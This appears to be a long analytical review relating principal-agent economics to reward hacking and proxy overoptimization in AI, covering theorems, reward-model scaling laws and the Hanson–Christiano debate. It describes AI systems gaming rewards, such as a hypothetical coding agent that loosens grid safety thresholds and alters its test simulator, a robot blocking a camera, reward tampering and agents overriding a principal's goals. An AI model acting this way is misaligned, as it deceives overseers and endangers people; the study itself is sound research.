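Neth has two objections to compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail. The first is that optimizing a proxy can still leave the person better off if the floors, the lowest values the attributes can take, are high enough. His example has two attributes, happiness and beauty, each with a floor of 0. Maximizing happiness alone leads to a state worth about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who starts with 3 of each, which is worth 6, but a gain for someone who starts with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

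This objection is correct, and it limits what the theorem implies about actual AI systems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that their result guarantees overoptimization will eventually occur, but the guarantee depends on the second condition, that things become bad enough before the unmeasured attributes reach their minimum. Whether this condition holds depends on the attribute. It may fail for the variety of posts in a news feed, since even the minimum may be tolerable, but it is more likely to hold for human health, where the minimum is death.

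Neth's second objection is that compactness rules out any objective with a worst possible value. If nothing can be worth less than 0, then every feasible state is worth at least 0, and the set of feasible states is unbounded. He applies an S-shaped function to the objective in his example, which ranks all states as before but never falls below 0. Compactness fails, yet the robot does the same thing and the person minds in the same way. The objection is less serious than it looks, because the theorem's proof covers these cases even though its wording excludes them. The first half of the proof deals with one value of u at a time and needs compactness only for that value. In Neth's modified example the set is compact for every u above 0, so low enough floors still push the true objective as close to its worst value as we like.

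Neth also points out that such results concern the long run and don't show how soon the trouble starts. Showing that would require assumptions about the path. The rise in the first two rows of the table isn't guaranteed either, since a black-box robot might first wreck the untested skills and only later put the hours to use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make further assumptions about the path when they analyse robots that leave unmeasured attributes alone and people who revise the proxy as they go.

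### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a constraint that represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. In their plot, the true objective rises, levels off and then falls, and they state that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2.

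A squared term in C does not quite fit the model, which requires C to rise with every attribute, because a square gets smaller as a negative number rises toward zero. Lowering diversity from 0 to −3 would therefore use as many resources as raising it to 3, and the system would gain nothing by it. The system stops at zero if the floor is zero or lower.

The best state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. The proxy optimum has revenue and engagement at about 7.07 and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, which is feasible and totals 16. If it raises revenue and engagement together, the total climbs to 20 and then drops to 14.1, reproducing the curve in the paper. The designer ends up worse off than at the start, but the loss is modest and no change in the floors could increase it.

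The outcome in this example also depends on how many attributes the proxy leaves out. A proxy with three of the four attributes leads to a total of 17.3, better than the starting point of 16, and a proxy with only one leads to 10. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, by contrast, leaving out a single attribute is enough for unlimited loss. The recommender illustrates Theorem 1 and overoptimization in general, but to illustrate unlimited loss it would need a constraint like Neth's, in which lowering an attribute further always frees some resources.

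### Proxies that could mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict definition of when a proxy is safe to optimize, whatever path training takes. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

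Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot might ignore the kitchen, but no choice of rooms with a higher proxy reward is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth twice as much to the owner. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards them equally is also unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, even though they are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

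These proxies are safe only if the robot cannot act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with a probability of 10 percent, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom gives the first policy 0.1 and the second 0, but the policies are worth 0.1 and 1 to the owner, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include random ones that can vary a little in every direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or be constant, and therefore useless. Karwowski and colleagues compare rewards by the angle between them, which helps show why. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small change in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are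 nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because such a change is still possible among them. If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, though it may not be one that anyone would think of using.

Skalse and colleagues describe Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result as applying only where marginal utility decreases and opportunity cost increases, though one of these conditions can be enough. In the timetable example, the cost in resources is constant. Skalse and colleagues' own theorem requires neither condition, nor any floors or shared resources, but its conclusion is much weaker. It shows that there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, but not that training would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. They write that "hackability is far from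 a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also includes cases where the proxy undervalues a very good outcome, so a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy leaves the dishes dirty but solves climate change.

Engineers often hope to give a system a narrow task without encoding human values in general. But Skalse and colleagues argue that if we regard the reward for the narrow task as a proxy for those broader values, it will be hackable. They therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

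### Objectives that leave nothing out

Even with a complete list of attributes, which Theorem 2 could suggest as the remedy, an agent can make the wrong trade-offs between them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) investigates this case. In its model, researchers ensure before deployment that the agent values every attribute that people value. The agent then optimizes with increasing power, until practically all the probability is on the states it values most.

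Cross and colleagues prove that, if the range of feasible states is bounded, some proxy that values every attribute drives human value to η or lower if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has a human value of η or lower. The frontier is the set of states in which one attribute can't be raised without lowering another. An agent that values every attribute will always end up on the frontier, but with the wrong trade-offs it could end up at any point there, including the one people like least. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

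We can test this on the timetable. Suppose both kinds of skill have a floor of −5 and the proxy is 2s₁ + s₂, which counts tested skills double. Each unit moved to tested skills still raises the proxy by 1, so the program goes all the way to (5, −5), just as it would if the proxy left out untested skills. The true objective there is −148. If the proxy is instead −2e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), which has the same wrong weights but the right shape, the program stops at about (0.35, −0.35), where the true objective is −2.12, close to the best possible value of −2. The error in the weights is almost harmless in this second proxy because, unlike the first, it treats a shortage as more serious as it grows.

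Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are wrong about only a few states. Two railway switches have four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains collide. A proxy that matches the first three values and gives the collision a value of 1 is right about three of the four states, but an agent that optimizes it will crash the trains. If the number of states is finite and people regard none of them as perfect, one error is enough to produce such a proxy. If people regard some states as perfect, and their values take at least three levels, the proxy has to be wrong about all the perfect states and at least one other. In a continuous world, no sampling test can rule out such a proxy, however strict the test is, because the error can be a spike too narrow for the samples to reveal.

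These are all claims that a bad proxy exists. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers every incomplete proxy that meets its conditions, whereas Cross and colleagues show only that some harmful proxy can pass the researchers' tests. They acknowledge that the proxy with the spike isn't particularly natural, and that finding the probability of a catastrophe would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. Someone who valued train crashes above everything else would also pass most tests of good judgment, but we don't usually worry about such people. We would have more reason to worry about AI systems if there were evidence that their errors tend to lie where optimization leads.

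### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Their model uses outcomes instead of attributes and resource limits. Each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1, and the designer must fix a proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. The agent then learns how the world works and does whatever maximizes the proxy. They call such objectives consequentialist because the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

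Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorant agent. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second knows the world perfectly but maximizes a reward chosen without regard to the designer's wishes, so it would competently rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary. They assume that the second outcome is much worse than the first, and they count a result as catastrophic if its value falls below some threshold V† between the two.

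One example is an imagined coding agent that manages the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which leaves the grid vulnerable to a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could not have gotten these changes accepted.

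Their main theorem states that an agent can stay above the threshold on average only if the proxy carries at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it measures how far V† is above what an agent with an arbitrary reward would achieve, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number p is the chance that a capable agent can attain a given outcome, for whichever outcome has the highest such chance. If it is small, the designer can't just identify one safe outcome, because that one will probably turn out to be impossible. She needs a long list of alternatives.

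If V† is 0.5 and the corresponding figure for an arbitrary reward is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must contain about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is too much to write out by hand, but it would fit on a memory stick. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might have to include millions or billions of outcomes. The first estimate seems too high, because by their own analysis D depends on how rare the safe outcomes are, not on how long each takes to describe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to single one out, even if a full record of it would take terabytes.

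The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one is good reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences aren't like that, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one the next day. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. Here p is the chance of attaining some outcome in the group. They argue that p may be just as small as before, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for narrow groups. But if a designer could describe a broad group such as "the grid works and nobody gets hurt", and a capable agent could attain it half the time, the bound in the example would fall to about 8 bits. Because this is only a lower bound, 8 bits might not be enough, but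 the theorem would no longer show that the task is impossible.

Rewards in this model can't fall below −1, so the model avoids Neth's complaint about objectives with no worst value. It also doesn't need particular attributes to have low minimum values. It depends instead on the assumption that arbitrary optimization leads to terrible outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues defend with examples like the humanoid robot.

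They also prove that less capable agents can be useful with very little information, a result they call Goldilocks' law. The agent balances maximizing the proxy against a penalty for departing from its uninformed behaviour. As long as some uninformed policies are better than others, then for any limit on information above zero, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than it would uninformed. With too much pressure, the same agent may cause a catastrophe. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but a designer would still have to find them without being able to write down the true reward.

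## The two models compared, premise by premise

Holmström and Milgrom's contractor abandons careful work as soon as a bonus rewards speed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot reduces every unmeasured attribute to its minimum. Nearly the same argument proves both results. If any of the contractor's hours or the robot's resources go to an unrewarded use, the agent can gain by moving them to a rewarded one.

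The positive-bonus part of Proposition 1 is a special case of Theorem 1. Suppose the contractor has decided to work T hours. He then wants as much measured effort t₁ as possible, subject to t₁ + t₂ ≤ T and t₁, t₂ ≥ 0. This is the robot's problem with two attributes, a proxy that includes only one of them, and a lower bound of zero on the other, so t₂ = 0 by Theorem 1. This holds for every T, including the one he prefers.

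The two papers use this argument to answer different questions. Holmström and Milgrom ask which contract the principal should offer, and one of her options is to pay no bonus. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take the proxy as given and ask what happens when an AI optimizes it. The table shows which premises each result depends on.

| Premise | Proposition 1 (contractor) | Theorems 1 and 2 (robot) | Does a trained AI system satisfy it? |
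|---|---|---|---|
| Common scarce resource | Needed: his time | Needed: the limit C(s) ≤ 0 | Often |
| Agent's own cost of effort | Needed: depends only on total hours | Not needed | Only if something stands in for it |
| Adjustable incentive strength | Needed: the principal can set *a* = 0 | Not needed | Yes, but it may have no effect |
| Floors on attributes | Needed: effort can't fall below zero | Needed: Theorem 2 requires a low one | Depends on the attribute |
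| Curvature of value | Not needed | Theorem 2 needs it, in value or in the constraint | Depends on people's values |
| Risk aversion | Not needed | Not needed | Not by default |
| Baseline motivation | Needed: t̄ above zero | Not needed | Partly, after pretraining |

### Resources, floors and curvature

The exchange argument works only if the rewarded and unrewarded things draw on the same resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every attribute uses some of that resource. This is reasonable for a school timetable, where an hour spent on debate can't be spent on test practice. It is less reasonable for a chatbot, which can be polite and accurate in the same sentence, so rewarding accuracy gives it little incentive to stop being polite.

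*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) treats language models as agents with a limited budget of test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer. A designer sets the budget and writes a prompt, which acts as a reward function, and each agent produces the output that maximizes this reward within the budget. A bigger budget allows more output, but it doesn't widen the range of mixes the designer can obtain by choosing the reward. Similarly, the bonus for Baker's teacher changed how much she worked but not how she divided her time. For the language model, the compute budget plays the role of the bonus, and the size of the reward doesn't affect how much the model produces.

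Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan also allow for models that cannot avoid one fault without getting worse in another way, and they compare this to the substitutes and complements of the multitask model. This is an assumption about how language models behave. Their experiments, in which three OpenAI models compiled lists of references, were about the benefits of combining several outputs, so we can't tell from them whether a single model trades off its tasks this way.

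The premises about floors and curvature concern the world and people's values, so they don't depend on whether the agent is a builder or a program. For the premise about value, Holmström and Milgrom assume that a job done without care is worthless, while Theorem 2 requires that things get bad enough before the unmeasured attributes reach their floors. If we drop this premise, neglect becomes harmless in both models. In the linear version of the timetable example, the district lost nothing when the program sacrificed untested skills. If a homeowner valued an hour of fast work and an hour of careful work equally, whatever the mix, she could pay a bonus for speed and lose nothing when the contractor stopped being careful.

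### The economics does not depend on risk aversion

Holmström and Milgrom write that "risk aversion is not essential" to their analysis, and Proposition 1 explicitly covers a risk-neutral contractor. Risk neutrality therefore does not rule out applying the analysis to standard reinforcement learning, which maximizes average reward and ignores variation around the average unless the designer builds in some caution.

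The teacher's risk aversion, r, doesn't change how she divides her time under a given bonus. The conditions that determine her efforts, C₁ = *a* and C₂ = 0, don't contain r, because the noise in the scores is the same whatever she does. An agent who doesn't mind risk would therefore neglect the unmeasured task just as much under the same bonus. Risk aversion does make a strong bonus more expensive for the district.

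Holmström and Milgrom add in a footnote that manipulation could replace noise altogether. To see how, let an agent raise his measured performance either by working, t, or by manipulating the measure, m, with no noise, so that x = t + m. Work is worth 1 per unit and costs him ½t². Manipulation is worth nothing and costs him m²/(2k), where a larger k means that the measure is easier to manipulate. At a rate of *a*, he chooses t = *a* and m = k*a*, and the manipulation wastes ½k*a*². The surplus is

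*a* − ½*a*² − ½k*a*²,

and the best rate is *a* = 1/(1 + k). This is the one-task formula with k in place of rσ². So a principal with a risk-neutral agent and a measure that is easy to manipulate should offer the same weak incentive as one with a cautious agent and a noisy measure. The boat program exploited its score with no dislike of risk at all.

Risk aversion does matter for the paper's explanation of who should own a firm's assets. An agent who owns his equipment has a reason to look after it even if nobody can measure the care he takes. If he didn't mind risk, he could own the equipment and keep the full value of what he produced, and he would then divide his effort correctly. In the main model, employment can be the better arrangement because owning the equipment is risky, although another footnote sketches a version based on dislike of work instead.

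### Why making the reward bigger may change nothing

The strength of an incentive matters only if something besides the reward restrains the agent. A teacher responds to a bigger bonus because she weighs it against the burden of effort, which the district hasn't changed. If that burden doubled along with her bonus, she would teach exactly as before. A designer can multiply a program's rewards by 10 as easily as a district can raise a bonus, but this has no effect on a pure maximizer, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which state is best.

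We can see this by giving the timetable program from the previous section a cost. As before, tested skills s₁ and untested skills s₂ always add up to zero, the true objective is U = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), and s₁ starts at −1. Let the program maximize

*a*s₁ − ½(s₁ + 1)².

The cost is zero at the starting point and rises with distance from it. One more unit of tested skill earns *a* and costs s₁ + 1, so the program stops at

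s₁ = *a* − 1.

| Incentive strength *a* | s₁ with the cost | U with the cost | U without the cost (floor of −5 on s₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3.09 | −3.09 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −148 |
| 2 | 1 | −3.09 | −148 |
| 4 | 3 | −20.1 | −148 |

With the cost, an incentive of 1 takes the program to the best possible state. An incentive of 2 leaves the district no better off than at the start, and an incentive of 4 leaves it far worse off. Without the cost, any positive incentive, whether 0.001 or 1,000 per unit, takes the program to the floor, and if there is no floor the loss is unlimited.

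The example also suggests erring on the side of a weak incentive when the best one is unknown. The district can lose at most 1.09 compared with the ideal by setting *a* too low, but the loss from setting it too high has no limit unless there is a floor. The case for a weak incentive is a little stronger if the district has to compensate someone for bearing the cost, as it would a teacher, because the best *a* is then about 0.67.

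For an AI system, a deadline can have exactly the same restraining effect as a feeling of effort. If training raises s₁ at speed *a* and the designer stops training after one unit of time, the program again ends at *a* − 1. A bigger reward is then dangerous because it takes the program further before the deadline. A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, such as the one Laidlaw and colleagues tested, could also act as a restraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out all such restraints by assuming complete optimization, so incentive strength doesn't appear in their theorems.

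### What an agent does without a reward

Holmström and Milgrom can recommend a flat wage because their contractor works t̄ hours without a bonus and divides them as the homeowner asks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot does no such work without a reward to pursue, so its owner's equivalent of a flat wage is an off signal, which leaves the world as it was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the owner must guard against the worst way the robot might pursue its proxy, she can do no better than switch it off at once and gain nothing.

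Current language models fall somewhere between these two cases. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how developers start from a base model and then adjust it, for example with ratings from human evaluators or a written set of principles. The adjusted model already does a good deal of useful work before anyone rewards it for a particular task. A badly chosen reward could displace that work, just as it could displace the contractor's t̄ hours. Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy serves the same purpose in their definition of reward hacking, which measures losses relative to what the system was already doing.

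A model's existing habits may conflict with its principal's wishes. In 2023, Phelps and Ranson published an experiment in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted for a principal in a simple online shopping task. Both overrode the principal's objectives. GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training, while GPT-3.5 responded more to changes in who knew what. The experiment covered only old models and a single task, but it is a reason not to assume that an AI system without a specific incentive will do as it's told.

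In an ideal case of Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent's own preferences coincide with the principal's (in their notation, B = −C). The best bonus is then zero, and the principal loses nothing. If a developer could build such an AI system, rewarding it for any imperfect proxy could only make its behavior worse.

### Does the theory apply to agents more capable than their principals?

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual catastrophe in which machine learning makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, while the goals people care about fall behind. In his examples, companies deliver profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security. He also warned that systems that seek influence may spread until people lose control.

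The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this contradicts a large literature on agency problems. Agents can earn agency rents, which are gains they get because the principal can't see everything they know and do. Hanson expects these rents, and the principal's other losses, to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when the agent has more hidden information, when outcomes are noisier or when agents can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents are worse. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest.

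Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off, and he thinks anyone who claims that AI is different should have to show why. He also argued that it was too early to work on the problem because nobody yet knew the details of powerful AI. That argument is much weaker now that companies sell AI agents that browse the internet and carry out tasks on their own.

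In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong answered with historical examples of child rulers. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom courts and rivals can punish, and that we can't count on institutions to punish powerful AI systems. His examples show that agency relationships can fail catastrophically, but not that they fail more often when the agent is much more capable than the principal. As one commenter pointed out, testing that would require comparing how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult ones.

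Armstrong's objection also has little bearing on overoptimization. His regents broke their agreements, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot follows its objective perfectly. The objective itself causes the harm, so having a court enforce it more strictly would not help.

The most detailed response is *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson. They asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents, and he said it didn't. In his view, AI systems could grow rich on ordinary rents, leaving people better off in absolute terms but with a smaller share of influence over the future. People would be worse off in absolute terms only if a conflict followed. Carlier and Davidson conclude that agency theory can help estimate the rents but can't help predict what the AI systems would do with them. They concede that Hanson's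 reading of the original scenario was reasonable.

They also consider the older fear that a single, very capable system will pursue a simple goal in a disastrous way its designers didn't foresee. Most agency models exclude this possibility because they assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that a model without this assumption is easy to write. For example, a principal who rewards cuts in carbon dioxide, thinking only of carbon capture, may reward a chemical reaction that kills everyone. Garrett thinks economists may have neglected such models because the conclusion is so immediate, and that this neglect doesn't mean the outcome can't happen.

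Carlier and Davidson looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and found two. Hanson had said that such models exist and don't show huge rents. A reader asked him for examples and checked three papers he linked to, but in each one either the agent was the limited party or both parties were equally limited. The literature therefore gives little evidence for or against Hanson's view on this point. In the discussion of Carlier and Davidson's post, Hanson objected that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had plenty of reason to model this if it mattered much.

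Agency rents are also a poor measure of what a principal loses. In the Holmström–Milgrom model, the district sets the teacher's salary just high enough for her to take the job, so she earns no rent. Yet in the worked example, the best bonus for test practice alone left the district with a quarter of the surplus it could have had with perfect measurement. Carlier and Davidson point out that because AI systems are easy to copy, competition may keep their rents low. That would make the work cheaper, but copies with the same faulty proxy would still neglect the same things.

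More recent work has mostly favored applying principal–agent theory to AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have concepts for much of what AI researchers call scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals of its own. Those concepts fit agents with hidden aims well, but the robot in the overoptimization theorems has no aims beyond its proxy. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, calls principal–agent economics a robust framework for many of the problems AI agents raise, but also discusses its limits, including those of incentive design and monitoring.

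The timetable example suggests a way to reconcile much of this. Suppose the program's cost is ½c(s₁ + 1)², where a more capable program has a lower c. The program stops at s₁ = *a*/c − 1. A district that knows c can set *a* = c and reach the ideal state however capable the program is. This supports Hanson, because the district loses nothing by using a better program and may save on its cost. But suppose the district sets *a* = 1 for a program with c = 1 and doesn't notice when an upgrade lowers c to 0.25. The new program goes to s₁ = 3, and the true objective falls from −2 to −20.1. As c approaches zero, the program behaves increasingly like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot.

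Economic models usually assume that the principal knows the agent's costs and options, so she would never choose an incentive that left her worse off than offering none. This assumption, rather than any limit on the agent's intelligence, keeps her losses modest in the Holmström–Milgrom model. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, noted that since the industrial revolution people have used more proxies and optimized them harder, while life has kept improving. This is some evidence that principals usually notice problems and adjust in time, at least when their agents are human and improve slowly.

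## What trained AI systems do when a proxy is optimized

Garfinkel's observation covers two centuries of human agents whose incentives nobody controlled. Researchers training an AI system can set the reward exactly, repeat the training and track qualities that the reward doesn't measure. They have often found that the score rises while some quality falls. This can happen in three ways, and the multitask model describes only one of them.

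The multitask model covers effort substitution, in which a system neglects an unmeasured attribute because the time or words that attribute needs would earn a higher score elsewhere. A system may also exploit an error in the measure, by finding behaviour that the measure scores too highly, or interfere with the measure itself, for example by altering the program that computes its score. The last two are forms of manipulation, so they don't require valuable tasks to compete for time or words.

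Interference with the scoring process is hard to separate from the exploitation of its errors. Some researchers call interference reward tampering and distinguish it from gaming, in which the system leaves the scoring process alone. Skalse and colleagues find this distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering like any other bad behaviour. They also mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. This could be described as exploiting a weakness in the reward model or as obstructing a sensor.

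### Gold and proxy reward models

Chatbot developers often collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measured what happens when a language model is optimized against such a proxy. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against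 a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized answers and the original model's answers. The gold score, which starts at zero, followed

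R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the early gains and β how strongly they reverse.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). For example, with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per question. At d = 4, the gain is gone. If a better proxy lowers β to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and moves to d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger, so the gold score peaked later and higher. They chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

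Gao and colleagues compare the decline to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, since a proxy that fails to respond to some relevant feature resembles an incomplete objective. But they didn't deliberately leave out anything that the gold model valued. They attribute most of the decline to answers that drifted away from the proxy's training data, where its predictions became unreliable. The effect of proxy size supports this explanation, because a larger model trained on the same labels makes fewer errors, whereas an attribute missing from the labels would stay missing at any size. They also write that the β term implies unbounded loss in the limit, but this is a property of the formula, which they could test only over a finite range.

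Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M). If the gain were proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion. A formula with log M fits almost as well, but under either formula the gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted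 answers that a fixed model had already written, so we don't know whether this relationship holds when training changes the model.

### Do more capable systems do more harm?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

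One traffic simulation used average speed as the reward, the same proxy for short commutes that led Laidlaw and colleagues' cars to block the on-ramps. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Only larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so a designer who tested only small ones would have had no warning of this behavior.

Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that wrong weights do harm less often than other flaws in a reward, though the evidence is only nine hand-picked cases. Four of the rewards included the right considerations with the wrong weights, and one of these did harm. Another four replaced or omitted a consideration, and three did harm. The ninth measured traffic only near the merge, and it also did harm.

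Effort substitution fits the insulin case fairly well. The reward measured the patient's health but not the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. In the Atari game, by contrast, an unrewarded quality improved. One proxy rewarded a plane for surviving and penalized it for shooting, while the true objective was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. Some networks also found a bug that held the plane still at the start while the clock ran. This exploits an error and involves no trade-off between survival and points.

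Gao and colleagues found no comparable effect of capability. They optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. The 2024 work on direct alignment found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. The results of Pan and Gao may differ because Pan and colleagues' larger networks could carry out strategies that the smaller ones couldn't, whereas both of Gao and colleagues' models could already write answers that the proxy overrated. Two model sizes are too few to settle this, but the traffic example doesn't show that greater capability always makes a flawed reward more harmful.

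### Qualities that the reward ignores

Recent experiments have tracked qualities of language models' answers that training didn't directly reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from Meta's open Llama family against a learned reward. Training on that reward alone didn't change the model's factual accuracy or expressed confidence. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for each token, or word fragment, a common way to stop models from padding their answers. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

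This looks like effort substitution. Qualifications and intermediate steps take words, so penalizing a model for each word encourages it to drop them. But the experiment doesn't establish that explanation, and Lamparth and colleagues offer a different one: the learned reward is too high for both length and confidence, so a model that can't gain reward through length gains it through confidence instead. They surveyed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift of this kind. Testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers can't rule it out, because the shift appears only in answers the model writes after training on that reward.

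One such experiment found no clear damage. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with wrong answers he had planted, with a bonus for confident language. He then measured its calibration, or how well its confidence matched its accuracy. The average mismatch on a separate multiple-choice test rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, well within the range of chance, so the result doesn't support the "collapse" in the title. The reward may have been too weak to change the model's behavior. Before training, the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled cases, and Sahoo thinks it resisted the reward. The test may also have been too narrow, since Lamparth and colleagues' model lost accuracy on open questions but not on multiple-choice ones.

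Training can make a model's reasoning longer or shorter. According to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning tends to make models reason longer, which takes more computation. Across models trained with different controls on length, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length and then levelled off or fell.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that a fixed critic, a learned model that scores each answer, gave longer answers lower scores even when they were equally correct. Among correct answers, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.61 as length grew. The language model trained with this critic changed the length of its answers in response. The researchers removed the bias to different degrees, but accuracy on new problems still peaked and then declined every time. As accuracy declined, answers got shorter at one end of the range and longer at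 the other. The critic was supposed to measure accuracy, so this is mainly a case of the model exploiting an error in the critic's scores.

### Two rewards at once

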